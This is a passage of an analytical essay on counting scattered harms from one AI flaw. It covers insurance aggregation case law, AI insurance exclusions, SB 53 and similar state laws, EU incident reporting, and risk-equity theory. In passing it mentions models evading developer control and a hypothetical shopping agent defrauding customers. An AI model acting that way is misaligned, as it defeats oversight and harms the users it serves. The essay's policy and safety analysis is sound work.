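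Under the Lloyds TSB wording, the assistant's maker would face the argument that its faulty training data is only background, like the bank's poor staff training. The maker has a better reply than the bank had, because a badly trained adviser could still have given good advice, whereas the update removed the warning from every copy. The maker could say that releasing the update was the act that made it liable. The answer may depend on whether the families sue over a defective product, which the maker released once, or over negligent advice, which the assistant gave to each patient.

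### One attack on the World Trade Center, or two

On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed two airliners into the World Trade Center's twin towers sixteen minutes apart. Silverstein Properties had recently leased the site and arranged about $3.5 billion of property insurance per occurrence from roughly two dozen insurers. The loss far exceeded that sum, so Silverstein argued that the crashes were two occurrences, which would allow it to recover up to $7 billion.

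Nearly all the insurers were still negotiating their final policies and had issued only temporary contracts that did not define "occurrence", so the courts had to establish which definition each insurer had agreed to. Silverstein's broker had circulated a draft policy that counted all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes" as one occurrence, regardless of when or where they happened.

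The broker had chosen this broad wording to help its client, who would have to pay fewer deductibles on related losses (Walker, 2006, *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC*). For a loss well above the limit, the wording helped the insurers instead. In the 2003 appeal, the court held that three insurers had agreed to the broker's wording, and that under it there was one occurrence, unified by "a single, coordinated plan of attack".

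Where the contract left "occurrence" undefined, the court decided that a jury could reasonably find either two separate crashes or one continuous, planned attack, and should look at evidence of what the parties had meant. One jury then found that nine more insurance companies and 20 Lloyd's syndicates had agreed to the broker's wording. A second jury found that nine other insurers had agreed to terms under which there were two occurrences.

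The World Trade Center attack was legally one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, though nobody disputed how the towers had fallen. The two-occurrence verdict was worth up to $1.1 billion to Silverstein, according to *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision* (Pasich, 2005). The appeal court upheld both verdicts in 2006, which entitled Silverstein to about $4.6 billion (Insurance Journal, 2006).

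In a London reinsurance dispute over the attack on the World Trade Center, arbitrators applied the unities test and found two events, the two successful hijackings, according to CMS. The High Court upheld their decision in 2013. According to InsureReinsure, the arbitrators found too little unity of time and location, although the towers stood side by side and one group had planned both hijackings. In the case about respiratory illness, however, another court accepted the attack as a single event.

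### Nurseries in a pandemic

UnipolSai v Covéa concerned thousands of small losses with no physical damage. The insurer Covéa had covered many British children's nurseries against interruptions to their business. The government told them to close from 20 March 2020, and they stayed closed until July. Covéa paid their claims and sought about £69.3 million from its reinsurer, UnipolSai.

The reinsurance covered losses above £10 million that arose from "one catastrophe". An hours clause let Covéa combine only losses that occurred within the same 168 hours, or one week. UnipolSai argued that a catastrophe must be sudden and violent and damage property, whereas the pandemic was a continuing state of affairs. It also argued that a closed nursery suffered a new loss each day, so Covéa could count only one week of closure. The £69.3 million in losses averaged less than £5 million a week over the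 whole closure, which is below the £10 million threshold.

Arbitrators, the High Court and, on 30 September 2024, the Court of Appeal all ruled for Covéa. They accepted that the unifying factor was the outbreak of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom, with its exponential rise in infections up to 18 March 2020. In a related High Court case, the insurer Markel relied on the government's closure order of 18 March, and the judge accepted that as a unifying factor too because the order was inseparable from the pandemic.

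BCLP's *English Court decides Covid-19 is a “catastrophe”* (2024) explains the High Court's view that a catastrophe must be a coherent and identifiable happening, but need not satisfy the unities test in the way an event must. It must also involve a "radical discontinuity" with what came before and be able to cause the losses directly. The judge distinguished between losses that arise from a catastrophe and unrelated losses that are catastrophic for an insurer only when added together.

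He still meant to exclude most continuing states of affairs. Menzies doubts that the test excludes them, because a long-lasting state of affairs can have a definite beginning and end. The Court of Appeal's ruling was also limited, because the court was reviewing an arbitration for errors of law. 4 Pump Court, the chambers whose barristers acted for UnipolSai, reports in *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024) that the court held that the arbitrators were entitled to reach their conclusion.

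The courts held that, under the hours clause, each nursery's loss occurred when the nursery closed, even though the cost built up over months. All the losses therefore fell within the same week.

The faulty update might count as a catastrophe, because it had a release date, ended when someone removed it, and raised the assistant's death toll a hundredfold. Even if it did, a one-week hours clause could leave the insurer with almost nothing. The nurseries all closed at once, while the update kills about 19 people a week for a year. At $50,000 per death, an average week's claims come to about $960,000, just below a $1 million threshold. The insurer might reply that the loss occurred when each deployment installed the update, but patients, unlike the closed nurseries, had lost nothing on that day.

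### Thousands of AI claims at once

The Financial Times article *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were among the insurers asking US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities linked to AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims from any use of AI.

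Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon gave the best-known explanation to the Financial Times, but later accounts of his remark give different numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, he said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that causes a thousand losses at once. AI News' *AI is too risky to insure, say people whose job is insuring* (2025) gives the number of losses as 10,000, and The Decoder gives it as "1,000 or 10,000". The number of losses looks like an illustration, not an estimate.

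The number of losses also means little without their size. A thousand claims of $50,000 total $50 million, an eighth of the single $400 million loss that Kalinich thought the industry could absorb. A thousand losses of that size would total $400 billion.

The losses may also fall under many policies. If all the families sue the assistant's maker, one policy applies, and combining the claims caps the payout at $20 million. If they instead sue a thousand clinics that each have their own policy, an aggregation clause in one policy normally doesn't cap payments under the others. The clinics' insurer could combine the losses only in a claim on its own reinsurance, as Covéa did.

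An insurer can avoid that exposure by refusing to cover shared failures at all. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes any event that could cause "widespread" incidents simultaneously. Under an ordinary limit, claims that form one event share $20 million, but under an exclusion for widespread events the insurer might pay nothing. A clinic with one death could be covered if a misread label caused it but not if the faulty update did, even though the clinic's loss was the same. But the update causes deaths on different days, so they may not count as simultaneous under the exclusion.

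QBE instead caps its extension for fines under the European Union's AI Act at 2.5 percent of the policy's limit, which would be $500,000 on a $20 million policy. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* predicts that many insurers will add AI exclusions when policies come up for renewal, and notes that courts have not settled how broadly the exclusions apply.

Customers who keep their cover still face the old question of how to count losses. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, discussing a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, write that losses from a fault in a firm's AI system could be one claim, with one deductible and limit, or many. The unities, the originating-cause cases and the Lloyds TSB ruling could all be relevant, but the answer would depend mainly on the policy's wording.

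Many of the organizations that describe this danger have a financial interest in it. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, and an insurer that excludes AI from ordinary policies can sell separate cover for it. PYMNTS reports that startups are already entering that market. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, names very large maximum losses as one of the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. Law firms that publish on exclusions advise clients in the resulting disputes.

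The fear of mass losses may still be justified, but the incidents in the news reports are weak evidence for it. One is a lawsuit for at least $110 million over false statements about a solar company in Google's AI summaries. Another is a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented and the airline had to honour. A third is the $25 million that fraudsters stole from the engineering firm Arup by imitating an executive. Each is a loss to one company, and none shows a single model failure producing thousands of claims.

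### What solvency explains

Insurers have good reason to treat shared flaws differently, even if every claim is small, because failures with a common cause do not average out. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of paying its full $20 million limit. The expected cost is $2 million a year, whether or not the customers use the same AI model.

If the 100 customers' failures are independent, $60 million in reserves covers three full payouts in one year, and the chance of needing more is about 4 in a million. If all the customers rely on one model and fail together, the insurer needs $2 billion once in 1,000 years on average. Investors expect a return on the money they set aside for that year, so the insurer has to charge much more for the same expected loss or refuse coverage.

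That higher price reflects the cost of keeping reserves, and a government or a much larger pool of investors might charge less for the same risk. The price doesn't show that the victims of a shared flaw suffer more than the victims of unrelated errors. Insurers limit their losses from one event to avoid owing more than they can pay. These limits apply to property damage as well as deaths, and they aren't evidence that a death in such an event is worse than a death in a separate accident.

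The harm can become worse if the insurer runs out of money. Families would then go without compensation, and so might customers with unrelated claims, such as a household whose home had burned down. That extra harm depends on the size of the claims and the insurer's reserves. A few very large, unrelated claims could bankrupt a small insurer, even though a thousand small claims from one faulty update might not.

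## Do AI laws and reporting rules join scattered harms together?

How an AI safety law counts incidents can determine whether a company has to plan for a danger at all, and whether it has to tell the authorities when people die. Three US states define catastrophic AI risk partly by whether the harm comes from a "single incident". The European Union's rules for banks instead combine small incidents that appear to share a cause.

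### How state laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

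A database of AI laws reproduces the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition of catastrophic risk starts with an amount of harm, which is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Then come the words "arising from a single incident", and a list of what the model must do in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
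- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York adopted this definition in 2026. The state's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of model conduct. An amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced critical harm with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches California's almost word for word.

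Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. Most of that law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its requirements for frameworks and independent audits take effect a year later.

Earlier drafts and bills dealt with grouping in other ways:

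| Version | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Words about grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | "Series of cyberattacks", for attacks on critical infrastructure only |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident" |
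| New York RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No single-incident condition |
| New York RAISE Act, amended, and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident" |

New York's amendment lowered the number of victims required but added a condition about how the harm happens. An attack that kills 60 people can now qualify, which it could not before. Sixty attacks that kill two people each could have qualified under the first version if the model's conduct was of the kind the law covered, but may not qualify now.

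SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had no general requirement that harm come from a single incident. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the words "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" appeared in only one of the bill's four kinds of critical harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, nevertheless summarised the $500 million threshold as damage "from related incidents". That is a reasonable guess at the bill's intent, but the bill had no rule for deciding which incidents were related.

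### Whether "single incident" applies to deaths

The sentence in SB 53 has no comma before "arising from a single incident", so the phrase could apply to both the deaths and the damage, or only to the damage, which comes just before it. On the second reading, more than 50 deaths would count even if they happened in separate incidents.

Most commentators take the first view, though few discuss the problem. The law firm Goodwin (2025) puts a comma before "in a single incident", so the phrase covers both deaths and damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) does the same for the Illinois law and describes California's definition as virtually identical. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, instead inserts "or cause" before the $1 billion, which separates the deaths from the damage, so "a single incident" applies only to the damage. The Future of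 Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* omits the single-incident condition and lists the model's conduct as a separate alternative, so helping to make a weapon would be a catastrophic risk regardless of the deaths or damage.

These are short summaries for clients and members, and a lawyer who leaves out a comma may not be taking a position. The legislature provides better evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the deaths and the damage as separate items and then adds that "such harm must arise from a single incident", which clearly applies to both.

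The list of conduct also favours the first reading. Grammatically, the list describes the incident, so if "single incident" applies only to damage, then so does the list. Any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would contribute to 51 deaths would then count as catastrophic, even without a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. It would be odd for legislators to draw up such a careful list and apply it only to property damage. Against this reading, American courts often presume that a closing phrase applies only to the nearest item unless the context suggests otherwise. The drafters could have settled the matter with a comma, but the first reading is still more likely.

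The same committee's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53*, describes an earlier version of the bill with broader wording, under which the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A company's repeated failure to fix a known flaw might be a course of conduct even if it caused deaths in a thousand towns. The September analysis describes the later changes only as narrowing and refining various definitions. Still, a developer could argue that the legislature deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" to exclude harm spread over many incidents.

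### The faulty update under SB 53

Suppose the company behind the medication assistant trained its own frontier model, and a bad update was a foreseeable and material risk. If "single incident" and the list of conduct apply to deaths, the update's 1,000 deaths probably fall outside the definition. A thousand deaths in a thousand towns over a year may not be a single incident, and SB 53 doesn't define "incident". The missing warning also isn't on the list, because it doesn't involve weapons, the model hasn't escaped anyone's control, and a careless omission is not murder or assault. The list would therefore exclude the update even if all 1,000 patients died in one hospital on one day.

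If the closing words apply only to damage, the same update does count as a catastrophe. Its toll is twenty times the threshold, and it would not have to meet the single-incident condition or match anything on the list.

SB 1047 might have covered the update more easily. One of its categories was "mass casualties" from conduct that had limited human oversight and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. A serious enough failure to warn could be grossly negligent. But the bill did not define "mass casualties", so it was also unclear whether casualties in separate towns would be counted together.

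Other flaws do fit SB 53's list, and for those the counting rule matters under either reading. Suppose a flaw leads an AI shopping agent to trick customers out of their money, and over a year it takes an average of $1,100 from each of a million people. Theft by false pretence is on the list, and the total is $1.1 billion. The company has a critical safety incident to report if the shared flaw makes the thefts a single incident, but not if each theft counts separately, because the largest involves perhaps a few thousand dollars. Courts have ruled on similar disputes over insurance contracts, but those rulings don't bind a court interpreting a safety law.

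Grouping harms makes no difference to some of the other reporting duties, because one injured person is enough to trigger them. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model, and any unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if it causes death or bodily injury.

California also lets the public report critical safety incidents, but a report has to give the incident's date and the reasons it qualifies. A doctor who saw only one of the assistant's victims could give the date but not the reasons. A system that accepts only reports of catastrophes will therefore receive few of the small reports that could reveal a catastrophe. Officials must also review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

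The legislature was aware that one flaw can do harm in many places. The September analysis warned that widespread use of a few frontier models could expose healthcare and finance to systemic failures if a model had flaws or bugs. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, but not of what counts as a single incident. New York may have more room to act because, as Cooley points out, its regulator can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

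### Severe harm in developers' own frameworks

AI companies set much higher thresholds before these laws existed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe.

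Neither definition requires the harm to come from a single incident, so scattered deaths could in principle add up. But the faulty update's 1,000 deaths would fall short of "thousands" even if a company counted them all. If the flaw stayed hidden for three years, it would kill about 3,000 people, and the company would need to know whether deaths in different years belong to the same harm. Both frameworks also deal mainly with specific dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and neither company wrote its definition with ordinary product defects in mind.

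California now requires large developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The legal definition starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries, so a company that planned only for thousands of deaths would miss many events the law covers.

### Rules that add small incidents together

Banks and other financial firms in the European Union have an explicit aggregation rule. It belongs to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied since January 2025 and requires firms to report major computer incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the criteria. Under Article 8(2), several minor incidents count as one major incident if:

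- they occurred at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Under the criteria, an incident that disrupts a critical service is generally major if it passes two measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients and €100,000 in costs. Suppose a bank's AI payment system fails six times in six months because of one bug. Each failure costs the bank €20,000 and affects 20,000 different clients. No single failure passes either threshold, but together they cost €120,000 and affect 120,000 clients, so the bank must report one major incident. Springflod's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), which reproduces a related regulation, adds that firms must report such incidents "in an aggregated form".

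The word "apparent" makes the rule practical, because a bank doesn't have to prove that the failures share a cause, which could take months. Engineers who classify failures at US nuclear plants face the same uncertainty and give doubtful cases partial weight. A bank can't do that when it must either report the failures or not.

A similar rule for the medication assistant, with SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths, would treat the faulty update as one major incident after about 19 days, when the 51st patient died. If the company released the update to only 10,000 deployments, about five people would die in six months and the rule would never apply. That seems right for identifying disasters, but it would be a mistake if the aim is to find the flaw before the full release.

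DORA's rule has a serious gap for AI because each firm counts only its own incidents. If 200 banks use one AI model and a flaw in it causes one minor failure at each, no bank has two incidents to combine. Likewise, if each of the assistant's victims was the patient of a different clinic, a rule that applied to clinics would not join the harms, because each clinic would have only one case. The duty to combine incidents would have to fall on the company that makes the model, or on an authority that receives reports from every user.

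### The EU's rules for AI and medical devices

Under the EU's AI Act, a single death or serious harm to one person's health can count as a "serious incident". The provider of a high-risk AI system must report most serious incidents within 15 days and a death within ten days.

The deadline falls to two days for a "widespread infringement", when someone breaches EU law protecting individuals and harms their collective interests across borders. One version of the definition covers breaches by the same operator that have common features and happen at the same time in at least three member states. A shared flaw in one company's product could fit that description well. Joining the harms makes the company report sooner under EU law, whereas in California it can determine whether the company has anything to report. But the shorter deadline applies only if there is a breach of the law, and a flaw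 that nobody could reasonably have prevented may not be a breach.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents from high-risk systems was set to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission published draft guidance on the duty in September 2025. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, on which the duty depends, until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

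An assistant that advises patients on their medicines would probably count as a medical device in the EU. For AI medical devices, the AI Act leaves the reporting of deaths to the Medical Device Regulation. That regulation has two rules that join incidents, and they serve different purposes.

The first is periodic summary reporting. A manufacturer normally reports each serious incident separately. If similar incidents involve the same device and the root cause is known, the authorities can agree to accept regular summaries instead. Once the company had traced the deaths to the update, it might report hundreds of them in a single document. This grouping reduces paperwork but doesn't make the deaths count for more.

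The second rule, trend reporting, can expose a problem that no single case would reveal. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious, or of expected side effects, if the increase could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. It must state in advance what frequency it expects. After the faulty update, many patients who took the two drugs together might feel dizzy and recover. A sudden rise in these minor cases could lead someone to the missing warning before most of the deaths occurred.

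The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has definitions that governments can borrow. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or "series of events" in which an AI system leads to harm, so the deaths from the faulty update could be one incident. The paper reserves "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A thousand deaths in one town would overwhelm its hospital and undertakers, but a town with only one of those deaths would cope. Under these definitions, the update could therefore be a single incident without being a disaster.

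### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, checked whether rules of this kind would detect the incidents they are meant for. They took ideas from public health, finance, nuclear safety and existing AI laws, and designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

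1. Did AI help to cause the harm?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Is the incident of a kind that always needs urgent attention, such as help with a biological weapon or a loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
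7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The fourth criterion is a clustering step modelled on DORA. If an incident shares a technical, capability-related or contextual root cause with earlier ones, the assessor treats them as one composite incident and judges their combined severity. The period over which incidents are grouped depends on the type of cause.

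They applied the procedure to ten incidents and asked when, and on what evidence, it would have raised the alarm. It classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The procedure worked best on incidents with a clear beginning and severe harm, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

The flood of sexualised images from Grok and the psychological harm among ChatGPT users each counted as severe only after the assessors grouped the cases in each incident by root cause. A single image or conversation would have scored too low to escalate.

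That result is tentative because the escalations rested partly on the assessors' judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that, by the scale's numerical descriptions, neither incident reached level 4, the level needed for escalation, in any one category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no method for adding those scores together. Clustering adds up similar harms to many people, but someone still has to decide how much distress, dependence and loss of dignity amount to a severe harm. Gomez and colleagues accept that others might have judged differently. Ten incidents are also too few to show how often such a procedure would fail.

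They conclude more firmly from the legal texts that SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together. The AI Act recognises that harm from powerful models can spread at scale, but they find no working method in it for detecting a pattern. The two-day rule for widespread infringements does join harms, but only after someone has noticed that they are widespread. They also point out that a mid-sized incident, such as a data breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people, would fall below SB 53's thresholds unless it also caused more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

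Because of its purpose, the procedure classifies an incident as "escalate" only if it is severe and spreads across borders, apart from cases that always need urgent attention. If the medication assistant were sold in only one country, clustering would correctly group its 1,000 deaths into one severe incident, but the procedure would still not escalate it.

### Harm without a starting date

Clustering works for the faulty update because the flaw has a release date and investigators can establish what it did. Gomez and colleagues argue that other harms, which they call "standing conditions", have no clear start or end and no single incident to isolate. Their main example is psychological harm from long-term chatbot use. Nobody can determine whether one conversation made the difference to a person who was already unwell, so even the first criterion, causation, is hard to apply.

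A second example they cite is a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found a severe potential to undermine users' control over their own lives in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, and that rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The study measured potential harm, not how many people Claude harmed. OpenAI's figures on distressed ChatGPT users don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed either.

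Reporting rules built around events don't work for such continuous harm. A company that must report whenever harm is present and crosses borders would report all the time, so its reports would no longer signal anything unusual, while a company that must wait for a distinct event would never report. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of harm and raising the alarm when it changes abnormally. Banks already do this with fraud, which never stops, by setting a tolerated level of losses and escalating when losses exceed it.

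The medication assistant shows how a tolerance could work. Ordinary errors kill ten people a year, or 0.83 a month on average. If the company had to alert the regulator whenever five or more people died in a month, ordinary errors would cause a false alarm about once in 50 years, assuming deaths follow a Poisson distribution. After the faulty update, the fifth death would come in less than two days. The company would then have to alert the regulator even if nobody knew the cause or had decided whether the deaths were one event.

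The same tolerance is much worse at detecting a gradual decline. If the assistant's ordinary errors slowly doubled, to 20 deaths a year, five deaths would occur in the same month only about once every three years. Roughly 30 extra people would die in that time. A lower tolerance would detect the decline sooner but cause more false alarms. A yearly count would be better at detecting slow changes but slower to detect sudden ones, so a regulator might need both monthly and yearly counts.

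A test for change also treats the starting rate as normal, so it would not flag 1,000 deaths a year if the assistant had lacked the warning since its first day on sale. Gomez and colleagues would also allow alarms at a fixed level of harm. This could solve the problem, but someone would have to decide what level is acceptable. They warn that without common standards, each developer will in effect set its own baseline.

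They claim that no AI framework yet uses abnormal change to trigger an alarm. That may be true of laws written for AI, but the EU's trend reporting for medical devices works on the same principle and covers AI products that count as devices. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside those rules, even if many people ask it about their health.

### The data a tolerance requires

Gomez and colleagues set out three steps that must be taken in order. The first is for companies and regulators to agree on categories of harm. OpenAI has counted signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking, while Anthropic's category is "disempowerment potential". These categories overlap, but nobody can add or compare the figures. International banking rules involved a similar task, and banks could monitor their operating losses against a tolerance only after they had agreed on common categories of loss.

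The second step is continuous monitoring. The companies' figures so far come from occasional studies, which can't show whether a rate jumped last week. The third step, setting the tolerances, makes sense only once this monitoring is in place.

Establishing a baseline for rare harms also requires a large number of users. At the medication assistant's ordinary error rate, a rival product with 10,000 deployments would cause, on average, one death in ten years. Its maker could not establish a baseline from deaths, and would have to count near misses or pool its data with other companies. Gomez and colleagues expect that reliable baselines will probably require data from several developers.

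Developers hold most of the information about what their models do but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report it. A company may see that its model gave dangerous advice without learning what happened to the patient, and the hospital that treats the patient may not know about the advice. Even complete data from AI companies wouldn't always be enough. One cluster in the test, a Russian influence campaign, was discovered through intelligence work, journalism and audits of news media, not through records of AI use.

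### Finding a pattern in individual reports

A limit on total deaths can miss a flaw that affects only a small group of users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such groups in a database of individual complaints. As each report arrives, the method tests whether any group, defined by features such as age or medication, accounts for a larger share of the reports than its size would explain.

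Checking the data after every report makes an analyst more likely to mistake a coincidence for a real pattern. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the chance of a false alarm however often the analyst looks. They also correct for the number of groups.

A simple test of this kind keeps a running score. Suppose 2 percent of the assistant's users take the first of the two dangerous drugs. The test compares the explanation that these users make 2 percent of the harm reports, matching their share of users, with the explanation that they make half. A report is 25 times as likely to come from one of these users under the second explanation (50 percent divided by 2 percent), so each such report multiplies the score by 25. A report is about half as likely to come from anyone else (50 percent divided by 98 percent), so each of those multiplies the score by 0.51.

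The score starts at 1. If the first explanation is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An analyst who tests 1,000 groups at once can wait for a score of 20,000 instead, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1 in 20. Four reports from users of the first drug and four from other people are enough to pass 20,000, since 25⁴ × 0.51⁴ is about 26,000.

If doctors reported every death immediately, the test would detect the faulty update in about a day and a half. If they reported one death in ten, detection would take about two weeks, and around 40 people would die by then. The comparison with other users would also direct investigators to the drug, whereas a rise in total deaths would not.

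Dai and colleagues tried their method on mortgage decisions and reported side effects of vaccines. Using only part of the data, it identified groups that researchers already knew to be at higher risk. Both tests involved known problems, and the harm from a new flaw may not be concentrated in groups that are so easy to define. The method would find nothing if a flaw harmed every group equally.

The results also depend on who reports. If a newspaper published a story about the first drug, people taking it might send in more complaints without suffering more harm. Dai and colleagues set out the conditions under which a difference in reports implies a difference in harm, and an analyst has to judge whether those conditions hold.

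### Matching cases by their source

Health agencies can also join scattered cases by comparing bacterial DNA. If people in ten states get food poisoning in the same month, each local doctor may see just one patient. Laboratories can sequence the DNA of the bacteria from each patient and compare the results in a shared database. Bacteria that are almost genetically identical probably came from the same source recently, so investigators treat the patients as a possible outbreak and ask them what they ate. Patients who live far apart and fall ill months apart can still belong to the same outbreak.

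In September 2013, US agencies began sequencing *Listeria*, a bacterium that causes rare but dangerous infections, from every patient sample they received. Over the next two years, they found more clusters and traced more outbreaks to a particular food than they had in the year before sequencing began. Some of the extra outbreaks were small and had previously looked like unrelated cases. How many outbreaks health agencies count therefore depends partly on their laboratory equipment.

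An AI incident report could include the equivalent of a bacterial strain: the model version, the instructions it received and the full conversation. For products from different companies, the name of the underlying model would matter most. SB 53 requires these details at most by implication. A report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

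The version number alone would not separate the faulty update's 1,000 victims from the roughly ten people who die from ordinary errors that year, because they all use the same version. Bacterial DNA is useful for telling cases apart because most patients carry different strains.

Unlike investigators of an infection, though, investigators of an AI failure can replay the patient's question on the old version and the new one. If a misread label caused the death, both versions will probably give the same bad advice. The test works only if the company has kept the old version and someone has kept the conversation.

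## Is harm worse when it comes from one flaw?

A large death toll can come from one flaw or from many unrelated errors. To find out whether the shared cause itself makes the harm worse, we have to keep the number of deaths the same and change only how the deaths are correlated. We can do this with an example involving just two people.

### Two people and three ways to toss a coin

Ann and Bob each face a one-in-two chance of death. One coin flip could determine whether both live or both die, one flip could determine which of them dies, or each could have a separate flip. Each person's risk is the same in all three cases, and the expected number of deaths is always one.

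| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected score at power 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One coin decides for both | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.15 |
| One coin picks who dies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Separate coins | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.07 |

Suppose two people each face a 50% chance of death. One coin toss could decide which of them dies, or it could decide whether both die or both live. A disaster-averse planner prefers the first arrangement, even though it guarantees a death, because it rules out both dying. Someone who cares about equal outcomes prefers the second, because it never leaves one person dead and the other alive. Someone who only adds up deaths is indifferent, because the expected number is one either way.

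Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give a formula for the chance that both people die. If their individual risks are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between them is ρ:

P(both die) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

For Ann and Bob this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which gives the table's figures for correlations of 1, −1 and 0. If two people's individual risks stay fixed, a higher correlation always spreads the death toll more widely around the same average. A shared flaw therefore moves their situation part of the way from separate coins towards the shared coin.

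People sometimes avoid sharing a risk and sometimes prefer to share it. The US President and Vice President do not travel together, so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should fly together if one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) use both examples in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. If each family member takes a different aircraft, one is certain to die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that they all survive and a one-in-four chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve. Each person's risk is one in four either way. The choice depends on the effect on the survivors, since a country needs someone to take over and a family does not want to live on without one of its members.

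### Why equal risk conflicts with disaster aversion

Suppose now that Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. The obvious way to make this fairer is to flip a separate coin for each of them to decide whether that person dies. Each then has a one-in-two chance of dying, but there is also a one-in-four chance that both die, which could not happen before.

Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this conflict is general. Anyone who prefers to balance individual risks, other things being equal, must also prefer an uncertain number of deaths to a fixed number with the same average. The conflict also arises in less extreme cases. If Ann and Bob face independent risks of 0.7 and 0.3, the probability that both die is 0.21, and it rises to 0.25 if each faces a risk of 0.5.

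Keeney's result assumes that people's risks are independent. Picking the victim by coin toss avoids the conflict because Ann and Bob face equal risks but never both die. Under Bernard and colleagues' formula, equalising the risks in the less extreme case makes a double death more likely only if the correlation between the two deaths is then above −0.16.

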